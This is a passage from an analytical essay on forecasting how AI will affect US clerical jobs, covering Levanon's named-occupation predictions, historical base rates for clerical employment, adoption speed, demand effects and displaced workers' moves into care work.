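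### Levanon's named occupations

Levanon has made predictions that the employer survey can test. He expects every release from 2027 onwards to show a deeper decline in clerical work and more weakness in professional jobs that follow set procedures. He expects employment of human resources specialists and underwriters, which had stalled, to start falling. For claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators, whose employment was still growing or roughly flat, he expects a decline to begin within two to three years, by August 2029 at the latest.

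He gives the recent past more weight than the distant past. The main weakness of his codifiability argument was that he had fitted it to occupations that had already shrunk, and he addresses this by naming occupations in advance.

Some of the predictions would prove more than others if they came true. The Bureau's previous projections already showed the number of claims adjusters falling by 5.1 per cent by 2034, so a decline would support Levanon's forecast only if it came quickly. The 2027 release will also pool returns from years that have already passed, and some of the deepening he predicts may have happened before he predicted it. He doesn't say how large a fall would confirm his forecast. Since his figures measure growth relative to the average job, he could claim success for an occupation that was growing more slowly than average. A recession would make the results harder to interpret,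 because employers tend to concentrate their cuts to routine jobs in downturns.

### The past as a base rate

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting point, then adjust for whatever is unusual about the present. For clerical work, the base rate depends heavily on which years the forecaster treats as comparable.

| Trend that continues to 2035 | Change over ten years | Clerical jobs in 2035 |
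|---|---|---|
| 1972–82 | +29% | 24.2 million |
| 1983–2002 | +6% | 19.9 million |
| 2002–23 | −9% | 17.0 million |
| The Bureau's projection | −4% | 18.1 million |

These trends come from surveys with different definitions, and the reclassification of shelf stockers exaggerates the fall after 2002. Still, extrapolating from the past alone can produce forecasts ranging from steady growth to a loss of nearly two million jobs. The years since 2002 are the most relevant, because by then demand for clerical work was no longer growing faster than machines could take it over. A forecast based on history should therefore start from a moderate decline rather than the growth before 1980.

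The case for relying on the past is strongest for predicting how quickly employers will adopt AI. AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators, and offices that buy AI still have to reorganise their work. The counterargument is that employers can add a language model to software they already own, without rebuilding a telephone exchange. Korinek and colleagues note that the adoption rates they assume for 2030 are low compared with how quickly people have taken up language models so far. Slow adoption also only delays job losses, though the delay matters much more to a clerk of 60 than to one of 25.

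Rising demand has also preserved clerical jobs before, when cheaper processing led managers to order more of it. If AI makes it cheap to answer customers, companies may offer help that they could not previously afford, and need people for the difficult calls. But rising demand has not kept clerical employment from falling since about 2000. To prevent further losses, demand would have to rise much more than it has in the past quarter-century, especially as AI probably saves more labour than earlier office technology.

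People who reject the base rate usually point to how fast AI is improving. No earlier office machine improved as quickly as AI agents did on the WorkBench test between 2024 and 2026, and the Bureau concedes that its methods are not designed for extremely rapid change. But employers have changed much more slowly than the software has improved. In October 2026, according to *Human Resources Director*, the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated that employment in the industries most exposed to AI had run only about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months. Companies had cited AI in 120,136 announced job cuts by September, though they may have had other reasons. Customer service is the exception that should worry optimists, because employment there has fallen quickly, whatever the cause.

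The breadth of the technology is a better reason for doubting the base rate. In a policy paper, Anthropic warns that AI may become a general substitute for human labour, with effects that many people would find "difficult to absorb". Clerks face a problem even if AI does not go that far. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators could still become typists. The Bureau now projects that the numbers of general office clerks, customer service representatives and most kinds of secretary will all decline, even assuming that technology advances no faster than before. Medical secretaries, whose numbers it expected to grow by 4.2 per cent in its previous round of projections, are one of the few exceptions.

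However, clerks could also find work outside offices. The Bureau expects private health care and social assistance to add more than 2.2 million jobs by 2035, about three times the number it expects clerical work to lose. Many of the new jobs will be in caring for elderly and disabled people. Displaced workers who find new jobs earn 10 to 20 per cent less than before, according to studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, and those who change occupation lose the most. The Bureau assumes full employment, so it doesn't have to consider whether a 55-year-old payroll clerk could do care work or would accept it.
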